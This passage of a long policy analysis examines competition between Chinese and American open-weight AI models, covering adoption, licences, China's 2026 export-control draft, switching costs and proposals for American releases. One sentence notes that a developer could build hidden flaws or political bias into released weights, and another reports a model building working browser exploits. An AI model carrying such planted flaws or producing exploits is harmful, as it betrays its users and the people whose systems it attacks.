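These accounts partly conflict. If Munga is right that developers will switch when a better product appears, Chinese influence may last only as long as Chinese models are the better offer, and Schiffer's expectation of lasting influence is too strong. Chan attributes the Chinese approach partly to a shortage of chips and money, so Chinese companies might copy the American approach if they had more of both. That is less likely if Osaji is right that cheap exports are a state goal.

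The writers also use "adoption" to mean both how widely foreigners use Chinese models and how much the Chinese economy uses AI. The robots and smartphones Chan describes could make China richer even if nobody abroad ever downloaded Qwen. An American factory that became more productive by using Qwen would add to American output, not Chinese. So a country can gain a great deal from AI without having made the models it uses, and download counts are a poor measure of that gain.

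### The case that capability decides

According to Munga, the Trump administration measures success by who builds the most advanced model. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the Senate in 2025 that America had to win both an innovation race and a diffusion race.

A July 2026 article in UnHerd argues that the American lead in AI capability matters. It says the lead worries Beijing, partly because a more automated Chinese economy would also be more vulnerable. On this view, wider use of AI can make capability more important, because an opponent with better hacking tools could do more damage as factories and power grids come to depend more on software.

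A few months' lead can matter more in cybersecurity than in customer service. The first country with a model that can find a certain kind of flaw can repair its own systems, or attack others, before its rivals have the same ability. American models still had this lead in 2026. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity when it came out but was "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American ones.

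However, an attacker doesn't always need the best model. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 used security fixes that hadn't yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. Military strength can also come from widespread use of AI. The UnHerd article itself says automation has shown promising results in increasing China's capacity to build warplanes.

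The commercial version of the argument is that the hardest work earns the most. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its staff's work, including coding, graphic design and planning research. According to Mantell and Stewart, no model reliably met Epoch's standards. The closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, while open-weight models struggled even with those.

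The test was small, with one attempt at each task, and Epoch ran it before K3.1 Pro was available. It is also mixed evidence for the frontier strategy, because the best American models still fell short on the open-ended work that Epoch would presumably pay the most for.

In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert expects the market to divide. He predicts that open models will take a growing share of repetitive automation, but he also sees an area where closed developers can pull ahead, possibly by training their models directly on user feedback. He thinks the long-term outcome depends more on economics than on ability, because developers need real revenue to attract more investment. If so, the most capable models must also be widely used, at least by paying customers.

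### Whether a lead compounds

The strongest reason to care about a lead of a few months is that AI can speed up AI research. If the best model helps its developer build the next one faster, a small lead could grow into a large one.

Suppose, for illustration, that an American developer starts three months ahead of a Chinese one, then uses AI to double its pace of research for a year while the Chinese developer's pace stays the same. The American developer makes 24 months' worth of progress at the old pace and the Chinese one makes 12, so the lead grows from 3 months' worth to 15. But the American developer passed the Chinese developer's current level only seven and a half months ago, so that is the lead in calendar time.

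If the Chinese developer also doubles its pace, but three months later, it stays three months behind. Each of those months now contains twice as much progress, so the difference in ability doubles from three months' worth of progress at the old pace to six. The published gap, measured in months, can therefore stay steady while the difference in what the models can do grows.

The American lead compounds only if AI speeds up American research more, or sooner, than Chinese research. Researchers at Moonshot and DeepSeek can also use AI and build on one another's published models, and distillation may give them some of what an American developer has learned. In Raschka's figures, the lag at release fell from 95 days for K3 to 64 days for K3.1 Pro. But two releases are too few to establish a trend, and the figures don't cover unreleased models.

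Access to computing power is a better reason to expect the American lead to grow. A developer needs chips to run AI systems that do research and to test the ideas they produce. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. Cheung and Wang (2026) report in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that leading Chinese AI founders say a shortage of computing power leaves their country roughly two years behind. That is much longer than the gap in model performance. Chinese developers have so far made up for much of the shortage, but this could become harder if research depends on running large numbers of AI agents.

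### What China gains from a free download

The case that use decides depends heavily on what China gets when someone uses a Chinese model. That varies with where the model runs.

| Where the customer runs the model | Income for the developer | Data for the developer | Leverage over the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| On its own servers | usually none | none | mainly through future versions |
| With an American hosting company | possibly a licence fee from the host | usually none | through future versions and the host's licence |
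| Through the developer's own paid service | usage fees | requests and answers | can raise prices or end the service |

Airbnb and DoorDash, which told Congress that they had never paid a Chinese developer, belong in the first two rows. Free models can still bring in money indirectly. Moonshot's revenue from its paid API has reportedly tripled since K3 came out (Sharma, 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*). Alibaba uses Qwen to attract customers to its cloud business, whose AI revenue helps justify about $17 billion a year of new infrastructure spending. Tech Policy Press makes the more modest claim that open models bring goodwill and exposure for now, and perhaps "a path to revenue".

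The financial part of the CSIS argument doesn't require Chinese developers to earn money from their models, because American developers can still lose sales to free ones. Kotasthane and colleagues list a wish to undermine American developers' revenue as one of five explanations for China's open-weight strategy.

The claim about data is weaker. As AISI explains, an organisation can host an open-weight model privately and send nothing back to its developer. This limits the feedback loop between adoption and improvement that the USCC describes. Alibaba can learn from a derivative model that someone publishes, or from customers of its own service, but it learns little from an assistant running privately inside Airbnb. Anthropic and OpenAI can see much more of how customers use their models, subject to their privacy commitments, so a developer might learn more from a closed model than from an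 open-weight model with more users.

Moonshot and the Chinese government also have limited leverage, because neither can switch off copies of K3 running in Texas. A developer could still build hidden flaws or political bias into the weights before release, which is one reason for security tests.

### How far the Huawei comparison holds

The Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE sold telecoms equipment to countries that couldn't otherwise afford it, often with credit from the Chinese state. Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, compares this with China's promotion of open-weight models. Congress first provided $1.9 billion to remove the equipment from American networks, then another $3 billion when the approved costs reached $4.98 billion. The work was still unfinished after six years.

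Sharma thinks Huawei's power came from customers having to return to it as a supplier. She says there is no publicly confirmed case of China using a backdoor in Huawei equipment for state espionage. Her main example of this dependence is Ethiopia, which ZTE offered $1.5 billion in Chinese state credit in 2006 to build a national telecoms network, without requiring it to liberalise its economy. Mobile subscriptions rose more than tenfold in five years, but the government lost so much bargaining power that it split the next contract between ZTE and Huawei to regain some.

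She accepts that the comparison fails for the weights, which customers can copy and keep. Replacing them doesn't require visiting thousands of radio masts. Her argument is about everything a country buys to go with a model, including chips, cloud services and training, and about the country's need for newer versions.

Malaysia announced a "sovereign" AI system in 2025 that ran DeepSeek's model on Huawei chips. A government that bought such a system would own a copy of the model but still depend on Huawei for hardware. Malaysia withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure. Sharma regards this as evidence that Washington had leverage too. Huawei has also opened a cloud region in Egypt, where it launched an Arabic language model, and promised to train 150,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa and 300,000 in Pakistan. American companies run similar training programmes.

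A country that chooses a Chinese model such as DeepSeek doesn't yet have to choose Chinese chips such as Huawei's. When DeepSeek released a new model in the spring of 2026, eight Chinese chipmakers had it running on their products the same day, but Sharma says moving a Chinese model to American chips takes days, not years.

The popularity of Chinese models also has not given China control over how other software connects to them. Willison tested K3.1 Pro through Moonshot's API with a tool designed for any service that accepts requests in OpenAI's format, and the tool worked. Developers who write software for that format can switch between Chinese and American models with relatively little reprogramming, although they still have to check that the new model does the job well.

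Free technology can bring a country influence over time. Hyperdimensional's *On Civilizational Triumph* argues that the United States derives great power from open-source software that Americans created and gave away. Americans also wrote the most popular licences, and American courts often settle disputes over them. Open-source software is a better precedent for open-weight models than Huawei in one respect, because users can copy software as easily as weights. But that kind of influence has limits, since other countries could use the software to build competing products.

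Sharma considers today's dependence on Chinese models shallow. Developers in Southeast Asia have deliberately built their main regional models on both Chinese and American ones, and many African projects rely on American cloud companies. A ministry that can retrain its system on an American model within a few months can still choose another supplier. She thinks the dependence could deepen if adapted models, software tools and trained engineers built up around Chinese models faster than users could switch.

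## Whether China will keep its best models open and cheap

Chinese open-weight models can keep putting pressure on American developers only if Chinese companies keep releasing new ones at low prices. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba have published their models because it suited them and the Chinese government let them, but they have never been obliged to publish the next one.

### Why developers publish their weights

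A shortage of chips is one of the main reasons Chinese companies release their models openly. In October 2022 the US government restricted sales to China of the most powerful chips for training language models, and a month later OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Chinese developers rushed to catch up, and open-weight models soon became central to their efforts, according to Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues in *Beyond DeepSeek*. In May 2026 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that China had only 5 percent as much computing power as the United States, Cheung and Wang report. Epoch AI's figures imply a share closer to 14 percent, but either would leave Chinese companies short of chips for serving customers. A developer that can't serve every customer itself loses less business by letting other companies host its model.

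Publishing weights also builds a reputation. Zhipu (Z.ai) kept its flagship model closed in 2024, but its leaders changed their minds because of DeepSeek's success with R1. Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu, said the company saw that it could become famous by giving a model away and then earn money from its API. He added that a Chinese company has to be open to enter the American market, because "people just don't accept your API". Other start-ups also learned from the attention DeepSeek received that an open release helps attract investors and staff.

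Alibaba has a further motive, since Qwen brings customers to its cloud business. Chinese chipmakers benefit too, because they can adapt their products to any model whose weights are public.

The state encourages this with subsidies, including computing vouchers from the city of Beijing, and it also has diplomatic reasons to do so. In July, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Shanghai-based body through which China promises to help developing countries with AI. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, argues that countries that receive free models will naturally accept the technical standards that come with them.

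Some of these aims don't require releasing the weights publicly. Cheung and Wang point out that Chinese ministries, banks and the military want to run models offline on confidential data. Developers could give them, and chipmakers, the weights under a private licence. Only building a reputation abroad, having foreign hosts serve the models, and diplomacy depend on a public release. Foreign hosts would matter less if Chinese developers had enough chips to serve customers abroad themselves.

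### The pull of revenue

Companies can easily change course, as Alibaba has. In January 2026 Chinese media described a dispute between Alibaba engineers who wanted to release weights in full and managers who cared more about API income. The company had kept Qwen 3 Max closed, and it later sold the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only through its API. With Qwen 3.8 it resumed publishing the weights of its Max models but followed Moonshot in seeking a share of outside hosts' revenue, according to Tech Policy Press. ByteDance has kept its Doubao models closed throughout.

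Graham Webster, who wrote the article and studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, thinks business reasons best explain why Alibaba closed Qwen 3.6. Alibaba owns a huge cloud network and can serve many more customers than a start-up can. If he is right, other Chinese developers may also close their best models once they have the computing power to sell access at scale.

Investors may push Chinese AI companies to charge more for their best models or stop releasing them openly. DeepSeek reportedly raised $15 billion in October from the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL. That much money would let DeepSeek give models away for some time, but its investors will presumably want a return eventually.

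Developers outside China are under similar pressure. According to daily.dev's summary *Open weights are quietly closing up*, Meta has stopped publishing the weights of its newest models, and the French company Mistral has added restrictions to its licences. The essay it summarises compares open-weight models to generic medicines, which hold down the price of branded ones.

### What Kimi K3's licence allows

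A developer can also publish its weights and still charge the largest users. Under the clause described earlier, a business that sells access to models needs Moonshot's agreement to use Kimi K3 commercially once the business and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over twelve months.

A host that sold only K3 at the July blended price of $6 per million tokens would reach the limit after 3.3 trillion tokens. Sacra estimates that DeepSeek's models handle almost that many on OpenRouter in a day. Any host that succeeded with K3 would therefore soon have to negotiate.

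The clause doesn't appear to cover a company that uses K3 only for its own work, however large it is. An airline, for instance, could use K3 to answer passengers' questions because it sells flights rather than access to a model. A company that sells a programming assistant built on K3 is a harder case, since its customers are arguably paying for the model.

A revenue share raises the lowest price a host can afford to charge. Suppose a host spends $3 on hardware and electricity for every million tokens and owes Moonshot 20 percent of its sales. It has to charge at least $3.75 to break even, since 80 percent of $3.75 is $3. Competition among hosts can't push the price below that unless Moonshot accepts a smaller share.

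GLM-5.2 has no such condition. Zhipu released it under the MIT licence, according to R Street Institute's *Model Panic*. That licence lets anyone host and sell a model without paying its developer. Each release has its own terms, so Moonshot could relax or tighten them for K3's successors, and Zhipu could start charging hosts for its next model.

### Xi's speech and the reported meetings

In his speech of 17 July, Xi Jinping urged his audience to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", CNAS reports. He also warned that AI was advancing at a staggering speed, and called for laws, monitoring and emergency response systems to keep it secure. Webster notes that openness came under the first of Xi's four views on AI development, while the second was a demand for "security and controllability". Xi's wording on open source goes back to a plan from 2017, before large language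 models existed. Webster concludes that the government wants both openness and control and hasn't decided how to balance them.

Reuters reported in early July that Chinese officials had already talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). The options went as far as barring public release. Officials also suggested treating the leak or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law.

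OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* describes a narrower idea, in which foreigners could still pay to use some models but could no longer download their weights. Companies reportedly warned regulators that tighter controls would make it harder for them to compete abroad (TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*). The government hadn't published any rule at that point.

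Meanwhile, Chinese legal scholars were proposing what they call tiered governance. Cheung and Wang, writing for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, describe a scheme that Chen Bing of Nankai University presented in May at a meeting convened by China's Supreme People's Court. Developers of basic models would only have to file paperwork. Frontier models would face export controls and a security assessment, and developers would generally not publish technology that bears on national security. Another scholar, Huang Li, would forbid the release of any model that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons.

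Cheung and Wang write in their summary that Beijing is "converging" on this approach. That was too strong for August, when, as they acknowledge, scholars and party media were still discussing it.

### The October export controls

On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence (Ministry of Commerce, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026, "Announcement No. 48"). The public could comment until 15 November, and the ministries don't appear to have published a final catalogue by early December.

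One part took effect at once. Until the ministries adopt the new catalogue, companies must register before they transfer a listed technology abroad or license it for use there, and they must name the recipient, country, purpose and expected value. These requirements suit an ordinary sale better than a public download, which has no single recipient.

The draft would treat a restricted model differently depending on how the model leaves China. The table summarises the ministry's answers, as given in Xie and Huang (2026), *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* ("The commerce ministry explains its revision of the export catalogue").

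| What the developer does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells access through an API, app or website | not a technology export |
| Provides a lightweight version that runs on a user's device | not a technology export |
| Publishes the weights | automatic licence, granted more or less on filing |
| Runs the model in its own cloud abroad | automatic licence may apply |
| Installs the model on a foreign customer's systems | needs an export licence |

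The draft exempts technology that is already public, so it doesn't affect K3's weights. It also leaves an odd gap, because Zhipu would need an ordinary licence to install a restricted model for a bank in Jakarta but could get an automatic one to publish the weights, which the bank could then download.

*DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) cites thresholds from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV. A model counts as restricted if it was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, has more than 2 trillion parameters, or ranks among the ten most capable in the world. Whatever a model's size, developers would also face restrictions if they trained it on data the state classes as "important", and an export ban if they used "core" data.

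A new model like K3 would probably qualify. Its 2.8 trillion parameters exceed the size limit, and it ranked third on the Intelligence Index at its release. It may well have fallen short of the training limit of 10²⁶ operations, though. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token, so with 104 billion active parameters, Moonshot would have needed about 160 trillion tokens to reach the limit, compared with the 36 trillion Alibaba used to train Qwen3-Max.

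The ministry says it consulted the main companies beforehand and that the draft reflects tiered management, according to Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026) ("Two ministries plan to ban or restrict exports of 40 technologies"). The scholars' idea reached policy within months, but in a much milder form. Chen wanted a security assessment for frontier models, while the ministry proposed approving their publication almost automatically.

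Chinese companies continued to release model weights. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 weights were public by 22 October (EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026)), and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, nearly three weeks after the registration rule took effect. Yuyuan Tantian announced on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights", but neither company confirmed this when Reuters asked.

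### Whether Beijing will go further

Webster argued in August against predicting a crackdown. He reasoned that Beijing can stop a release whenever it likes, so it must have found the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable. He also considered what might change its mind.

He doubts that fear of dissidents will lead China to ban open releases. The government already monitors the platforms where a dissident would need to reach people, and running the most capable models at full capacity takes millions of dollars of hardware. He finds cyberattacks on Chinese systems a more plausible trigger. But China was already vulnerable to skilled attackers, and a stronger downloadable model helps only attackers who also have the expertise and computing power to use it. A demonstration that a model could help create a pathogen might alarm leaders more, but they could still require safeguards,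 such as removing dangerous material from the training data, instead of banning releases.

Webster also thinks Chinese officials may feel they have time. If American models are about six months ahead, Americans should run into new dangers first, and Beijing could block its own companies' next releases after seeing what went wrong. Waiting works only if the danger shows up in a model that Americans have released or talked about, and if officials can tell which Chinese models have reached the dangerous level. CNAS warns that without reliable tests some of these judgements may be wrong, and nobody can recall a model once it has spread.

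Other analysts expected Beijing to restrict access to China's best models. Two weeks before the draft, *The Looming Closure of China’s AI Frontier* (Fedasiuk, 2026) predicted that China's most powerful models would probably not remain freely downloadable. In *China’s AI Has a Winning Formula. America, Don’t Panic*, Hsu called China's generosity "always temporary", based on the reported meetings.

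The draft gives each side some support. The ministries propose to ban exports of AI technology that generates malicious code and to restrict technology that helps find security flaws. This fits Webster's view that cyber risk was a plausible trigger. It isn't clear how the ministries would treat a general model such as GLM-5.3, which can also build working attacks. But they chose easy approval over a ban on releases, largely as Webster expected.

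CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published in October, described the draft as signalling a potential shift in Beijing's longtime embrace of open-weight models. "Potential" seems the right word. Catherine Thorbecke puts it more bluntly in her Straits Times column *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), writing that Beijing isn't shutting off the supply but is making clear that it can. If the catalogue takes effect, licences would be automatic, but the ministry could start refusing or delaying them without having to design a new system. Selling API access would require no licence, which would give developers a small extra reason to keep a model closed.

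### If new releases stop

If Beijing or the developers stopped publishing weights, existing copies would keep working but fall further behind the best closed models. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind them on 3 December by Raschka's measure. If nobody published a better open-weight model for a year, the gap would grow to about 15 months.

Competition would ease first for American developers on difficult work, where customers pay for the newest abilities. An old model would remain good enough for much routine work. If a Qwen model summarises Airbnb's support calls well today, it will probably do so next year, and at a lower cost if chips get cheaper. Old open-weight models would therefore still limit what OpenAI or Anthropic could charge for simple tasks.

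A delay could have much the same effect as a ban. In the invented example earlier, a lead of 64 days recovered only about $840 million of a $3 billion training cost. If Beijing made Moonshot wait another six months before publishing its weights, the lead over downloadable models would last about eight months and bring in roughly $3.2 billion, enough to cover the training cost.

However, Moonshot could sell API access during those six months, so the American developer would have the longer lead only with customers who won't use a service run by a Chinese company. Li's remark about the American market suggests that the United States has many such customers. In countries where customers are happy to use a Chinese API, holding back the weights would protect American sales much less.

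The "global top ten" threshold could produce such delays if the ministry stopped approving releases automatically. A model drops out of the top ten once enough better ones appear, and the ministry says it will remove outdated technology from the catalogue. Beijing could then keep the newest models in China and allow older ones to be released abroad.

Williams's claim that the American bet is losing ground to "a cheaper, open alternative" depends partly on decisions in Beijing. A halt to open releases would ease the financial pressure on American developers. It might also give China more leverage over users who rely on its models, since Beijing could supply new ones to some countries and not others. The ministry has already promised to ease technology exports for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization.

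### What it costs to switch

China's leverage would depend on how hard it is for users to switch models. Thorbecke writes that a cut-off could be devastating for start-ups and research institutions around the world. That seems too strong for those that run their own copies, because they would lose only future versions and could choose when to replace the version they have. Only customers of a Chinese developer's paid service would have to find another host or model immediately.

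Connecting software to a new model is often easy, since many services accept requests in the same format. Adapting the new model takes more work. When a company trains a Chinese model further on its own examples, this changes the model's weights, and the changes generally can't be transferred to a different model. A company that kept its examples can use them to train the new model, but one that downloaded a version someone else had trained may have to start again.

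Testing can cost more than training. Suppose an insurer's current model makes mistakes in 2 percent of claims, and the insurer wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a replacement that makes them in 3 percent. A standard statistical test would require about 3,800 claims for each model. If an employee takes five minutes to check each answer, checking both models takes about 640 hours. A company that sorts holiday photographs could accept a much less precise test.

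The replacement also has to fit the user's hardware, language and budget. Switching is easy when several models of about the right size handle the user's language well. A developer working in a language that only one open-weight model handles properly has no good replacement, even if the developer's software can run other models.

DoorDash estimated that replacing one model would take six months. If four engineers did the work at $20,000 a month each, it would cost $480,000. A large American company can afford that, but a small developer in Kampala probably can't. Replacing several models may cost less per model, because a company can reuse its tests and tools.

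The chipmaker NVIDIA argues in an industry letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, that open weights keep customers from being locked into a single provider. That is true of a model they already have, since they can run it themselves or change hosts, but they need people who can maintain it. The consultancy theCUBE Research warns that an organisation without such people will hand the work to a managed service and become dependent on that instead.

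National AI projects may be the most exposed, because governments that wanted their own AI still rely on others to keep publishing good models. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed projects outside the United States and China, 50 of which are developing language models. Of the 40 that disclose their approach, 23 build at least partly on an existing open-weight model. The index figures don't show how many of those models are Chinese, though Singapore's national programme has used Qwen.

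In June, Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) quoted a warning that poorer countries could end up with a "Huawei model on steroids", dependent on Chinese infrastructure that doesn't work with American systems. The model weights alone are unlikely to create that dependence. As with Huawei, a government would be in a much weaker position if it also bought its cloud service and its engineers' training from the same Chinese supplier.

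## What it would take to build competitive American open-weight models

Users who worry that China will stop publishing new models could switch to American ones if those were good enough, but until the autumn of 2026 they mostly weren't. In mid-October Meta released Muse Spark Open, and the start-up Reflection announced its first model, Beam. Lambert (2026) writes in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that without these two, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one. He estimates that the two models roughly halved the gap between the best American and Chinese open models. Moonshot widened the gap again 18 days later by publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon released its own model, Ergo, on 1 December.

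### The American models on offer

Ergo was the strongest American open-weight model at the start of December. Raschka found that on 3 December it was 177 days behind the best closed models, while K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese open-weight model, was 93 days behind. Ergo therefore trailed K3.1 Pro by about three months.

Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, activates 55 billion of them per token and handles only text, according to KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026), an article on a German AI website. Ergo scores 38 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, compared with 47 for K3.1 Pro. Willison reported 55 for K3.1 Pro in October, but the index changes its tests between versions, which probably explains the difference.

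Amazon's price for Ergo is $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens (Fried, 2026, *Amazon is entering the AI price wars*). A company using 10 billion input tokens and 1 billion output tokens a month would pay $13,000 for Ergo, compared with $18,400 for GLM-5.2 at July prices and $30,000 for K3.1 Pro.

Ergo's saving per task is much smaller than its saving per token. Amazon (2026) reports that Ergo cost $1.41 per task on the company's internal software engineering test, and K3.1 Pro $1.58. Ergo's blended token price is about 60 percent lower but its cost per task only 11 percent lower, so it probably used more than twice as many tokens. It was still faster, taking 14.3 minutes per task against K3.1 Pro's 21.7. In August, the input price of DeepSeek V4 Flash, which Amazon left out of its comparison, was about one-seventh of Ergo's.

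The table gives some of Amazon's results. The company keeps the first two tests private, and the other two are public.

| Model | Developer's country | Software engineering (private) | Very long tasks (private) | DeepSWE, software engineering | GDPval-AA, professional work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ergo | United States | 65.4 | 20.5 | 74.2 | 86.2 |
| Inkling 2 Small | United States | 51.3 | 6.0 | 67.3 | 88.4 |
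| Muse Spark Open | United States | 28.1 | 1.2 | 56.6 | 86.3 |
| Beam | United States | 26.4 | 0.8 | 42.0 | 81.9 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | United States | 4.1 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 78.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 58.6 | 13.1 | 77.9 | 89.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | China | 44.3 | 9.7 | 69.5 | 87.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | United States | 85.3 | 60.1 | 71.3 | 90.8 |

Ergo beat K3.1 Pro on all three of Amazon's private tests but on only one of the nine public ones. Amazon argues that private tests are fairer because no developer can have trained on the questions. But Amazon drew the tasks from its own businesses and presumably had that kind of work in mind when it built Ergo. Raschka's comparison, which uses scores from an independent firm, puts Kimi ahead.

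The results also suggest that an American open-weight model could compete on professional work, where most of the models scored within a few points of one another. Either they are all good enough for such tasks or the test is too easy to separate them. On very long tasks, Opus 5.5 scored about three times as high as Ergo, so customers with that kind of work would still have a good reason to pay for a closed model.

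Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active. Meta says the model can run on Apple's M5 Ultra desktop computers. Thinking Machines Lab, led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released Inkling in July. Dubach's *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code* reports that Inkling has 975 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active.

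Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra did very badly on Amazon's coding tests, but Amazon ran most of those tests itself, and the near-zero scores may partly reflect how it set the model up. Nemotron appeals to researchers because Nvidia publishes much of the model's training data, as Lambert points out in *Open Language Models* (2026).

OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, released in August 2025, are much smaller than K3, which makes them useful to people who could never run it. According to ETCentric's *Open-Weight Models Are a First from OpenAI in AWS Catalog* (2025), the larger one performed about as well as OpenAI's o4-mini on core reasoning and could run on a single 80-gigabyte chip. The smaller one needed only 16 gigabytes of memory.

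Licences are a weak point for the strongest American open-weight models. The licences for Ergo and Muse Spark Open set the same $20 million revenue limit for hosting companies as Kimi K3's, so competition among hosts can't push down the price of using these models as freely as it did for DeepSeek's R1. GPT-OSS has a permissive licence, as do Qwen, DeepSeek and GLM-5.2.

KIberblick sees no compelling reason for a company already running Kimi, GLM or DeepSeek to switch to Ergo. Matching the Chinese models may therefore not be enough to win back their users.

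### Why a developer might keep its best model closed

A developer that publishes a strong open-weight model may lose customers for the model it sells. Suppose customers who would prefer an open-weight model bring an American company $50 million a month in profit. If the company publishes one, those customers can run it themselves or pay another company to host it, and most of that profit disappears. The developer gains goodwill, outside improvements and perhaps some hosting business, but it may take years to earn $50 million a month from them.

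Publishing a model costs the company less once a comparable Chinese model is available. If four-fifths of those customers have already left for Kimi, the company can lose only another $10 million a month. Chinese competition should therefore make American developers more willing to publish models about as good as Kimi, but it gives them no reason to publish better ones.

Meta's choices fit this reasoning. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta launched a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, shortly before it published Muse Spark Open, and that it wants to keep Muse Wonder proprietary. OpenAI published GPT-OSS in the same month that it launched GPT-5, a much stronger closed model. In both cases, users of the open model could still upgrade to a stronger proprietary one.

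The risk of distillation also deters developers from releasing open weights. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) notes that the leading developers don't release even their older models, partly because they fear that competitors would train on them without the fraudulent accounts they now need.

### What chipmakers and cloud companies gain

Nvidia and Amazon can profit from a model without charging for it. Lambert lists this among the reasons companies support open models, and calls it commoditizing a complement. Complements are products people buy together, such as cars and petrol. When one gets cheaper, people tend to buy more of the other. Every host of an open-weight model needs chips and data centres, so free models help the companies that sell them.

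Amazon can give Ergo away and still earn money from running it, Fried writes. Customers are free to take the weights elsewhere, but Amazon has optimised the model for its own chips, which gives them a reason to stay. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes a report that it is unclear how easy the model will be to run elsewhere at first. A version on Amazon's newest chips produces up to 2,200 tokens per second, compared with more than 400 for the standard service. Millward's *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (2026) reports that this version is still in limited preview and that Amazon hasn't announced its price.

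Running Ergo independently is expensive but much easier than running K3. The smallest official version is 626 gigabytes and needs at least eight of Nvidia's B200 accelerators or four of the newer GB300s, according to KIberblick. At an assumed $4 an hour each, eight accelerators would cost about $23,000 a month. A company with the workload described above would pay Amazon $13,000 a month, so it would need to use nearly twice as many tokens before renting accelerators saved money.

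These commercial interests overlap only partly with the aim of competing with China. Nvidia sells chips regardless of which country's models run on them. Amazon also sells access to Anthropic's models, so a customer who moves from Claude to Ergo may just replace one source of Amazon's income with another. NVIDIA and Microsoft (2026) both carry an open letter in favour of open weights on their websites, and both benefit when more people run AI models of any kind.

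Start-ups without chips or data centres to sell have a harder time. In late 2025 Arcee AI, the small Silicon Valley company that makes Trinity-Large, spent much of its remaining cash on one attempt to build the strongest open-weight model it could. The main training run took 33 days and succeeded, according to OODA Loop's *The Race to Build an American Alternative to Cheap AI From China*. Arcee had far less funding than the largest developers, and its success shows that a small team can train a large model. But a company that spends much of its cash on one run may not be able to pay for the next. Investors question how much revenue Arcee, Reflection and a third start-up, Poolside, can earn from open-weight models.

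### A promise to keep releasing

Jason Hsu of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, wants America and its allies to release new open-weight models on a dependable schedule. Hsu reasons that developers will build on an American model if they can count on the next one arriving. A company that needs six months to replace a model, as DoorDash estimated, will be reluctant to build on one that may have no successor.

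The developers would have to bear the training costs and lost sales unless governments or customers agreed to help pay. They would be committing to a series of models, probably in several sizes, with each new version released before the last fell too far behind. Amazon has gone some way towards this. Its AI chief, Matt Wood, told Fried that Ergo was the first product of a model "production line" that the company had been building for about 11 months. But this is a stated ambition, and Amazon hasn't published a timetable.

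A voluntary schedule could fail for ordinary business reasons. Meta led the field with its Llama models, turned away from open releases and then partly returned to them within about two years. A fixed date would also pressure a developer to publish a model before finishing safety tests, or to publish a weak one to keep the promise.

### A legal safe harbor

The Manhattan Institute, a New York think tank, proposes to make the promise binding in exchange for legal protection. AI companies want to cooperate against theft, distillation and other security threats without risking prosecution under antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Congress would give them a safe harbor for that cooperation. Companies that used it would have to release capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

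This plan would need little government money because the developers would bear the cost through lost sales. The public would also face some risk, since companies allowed to share information about attacks could start discussing prices or release dates. In return, users would get models from the developers that currently have the best ones.

The safe harbor would mainly add deeper cooperation between companies, such as evaluating each other's unreleased models. An article in Just Security says the law is too unclear for companies' lawyers to let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies about security. But OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025 without any special protection. Lawfare notes that they used only released models, possibly because they feared that sharing unreleased ones would attract regulators' attention.

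If that cooperation saved a company $200 million a year and the required releases cost it $500 million, the company would decline. Congress could require less, but a company could then comply by releasing models too weak to draw anyone away from Kimi. Under the plan, developers would also accept more exposure to distillation in exchange for help preventing it. Delaying each release long enough would limit that exposure, but the released models would be older.

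### Public money for open research

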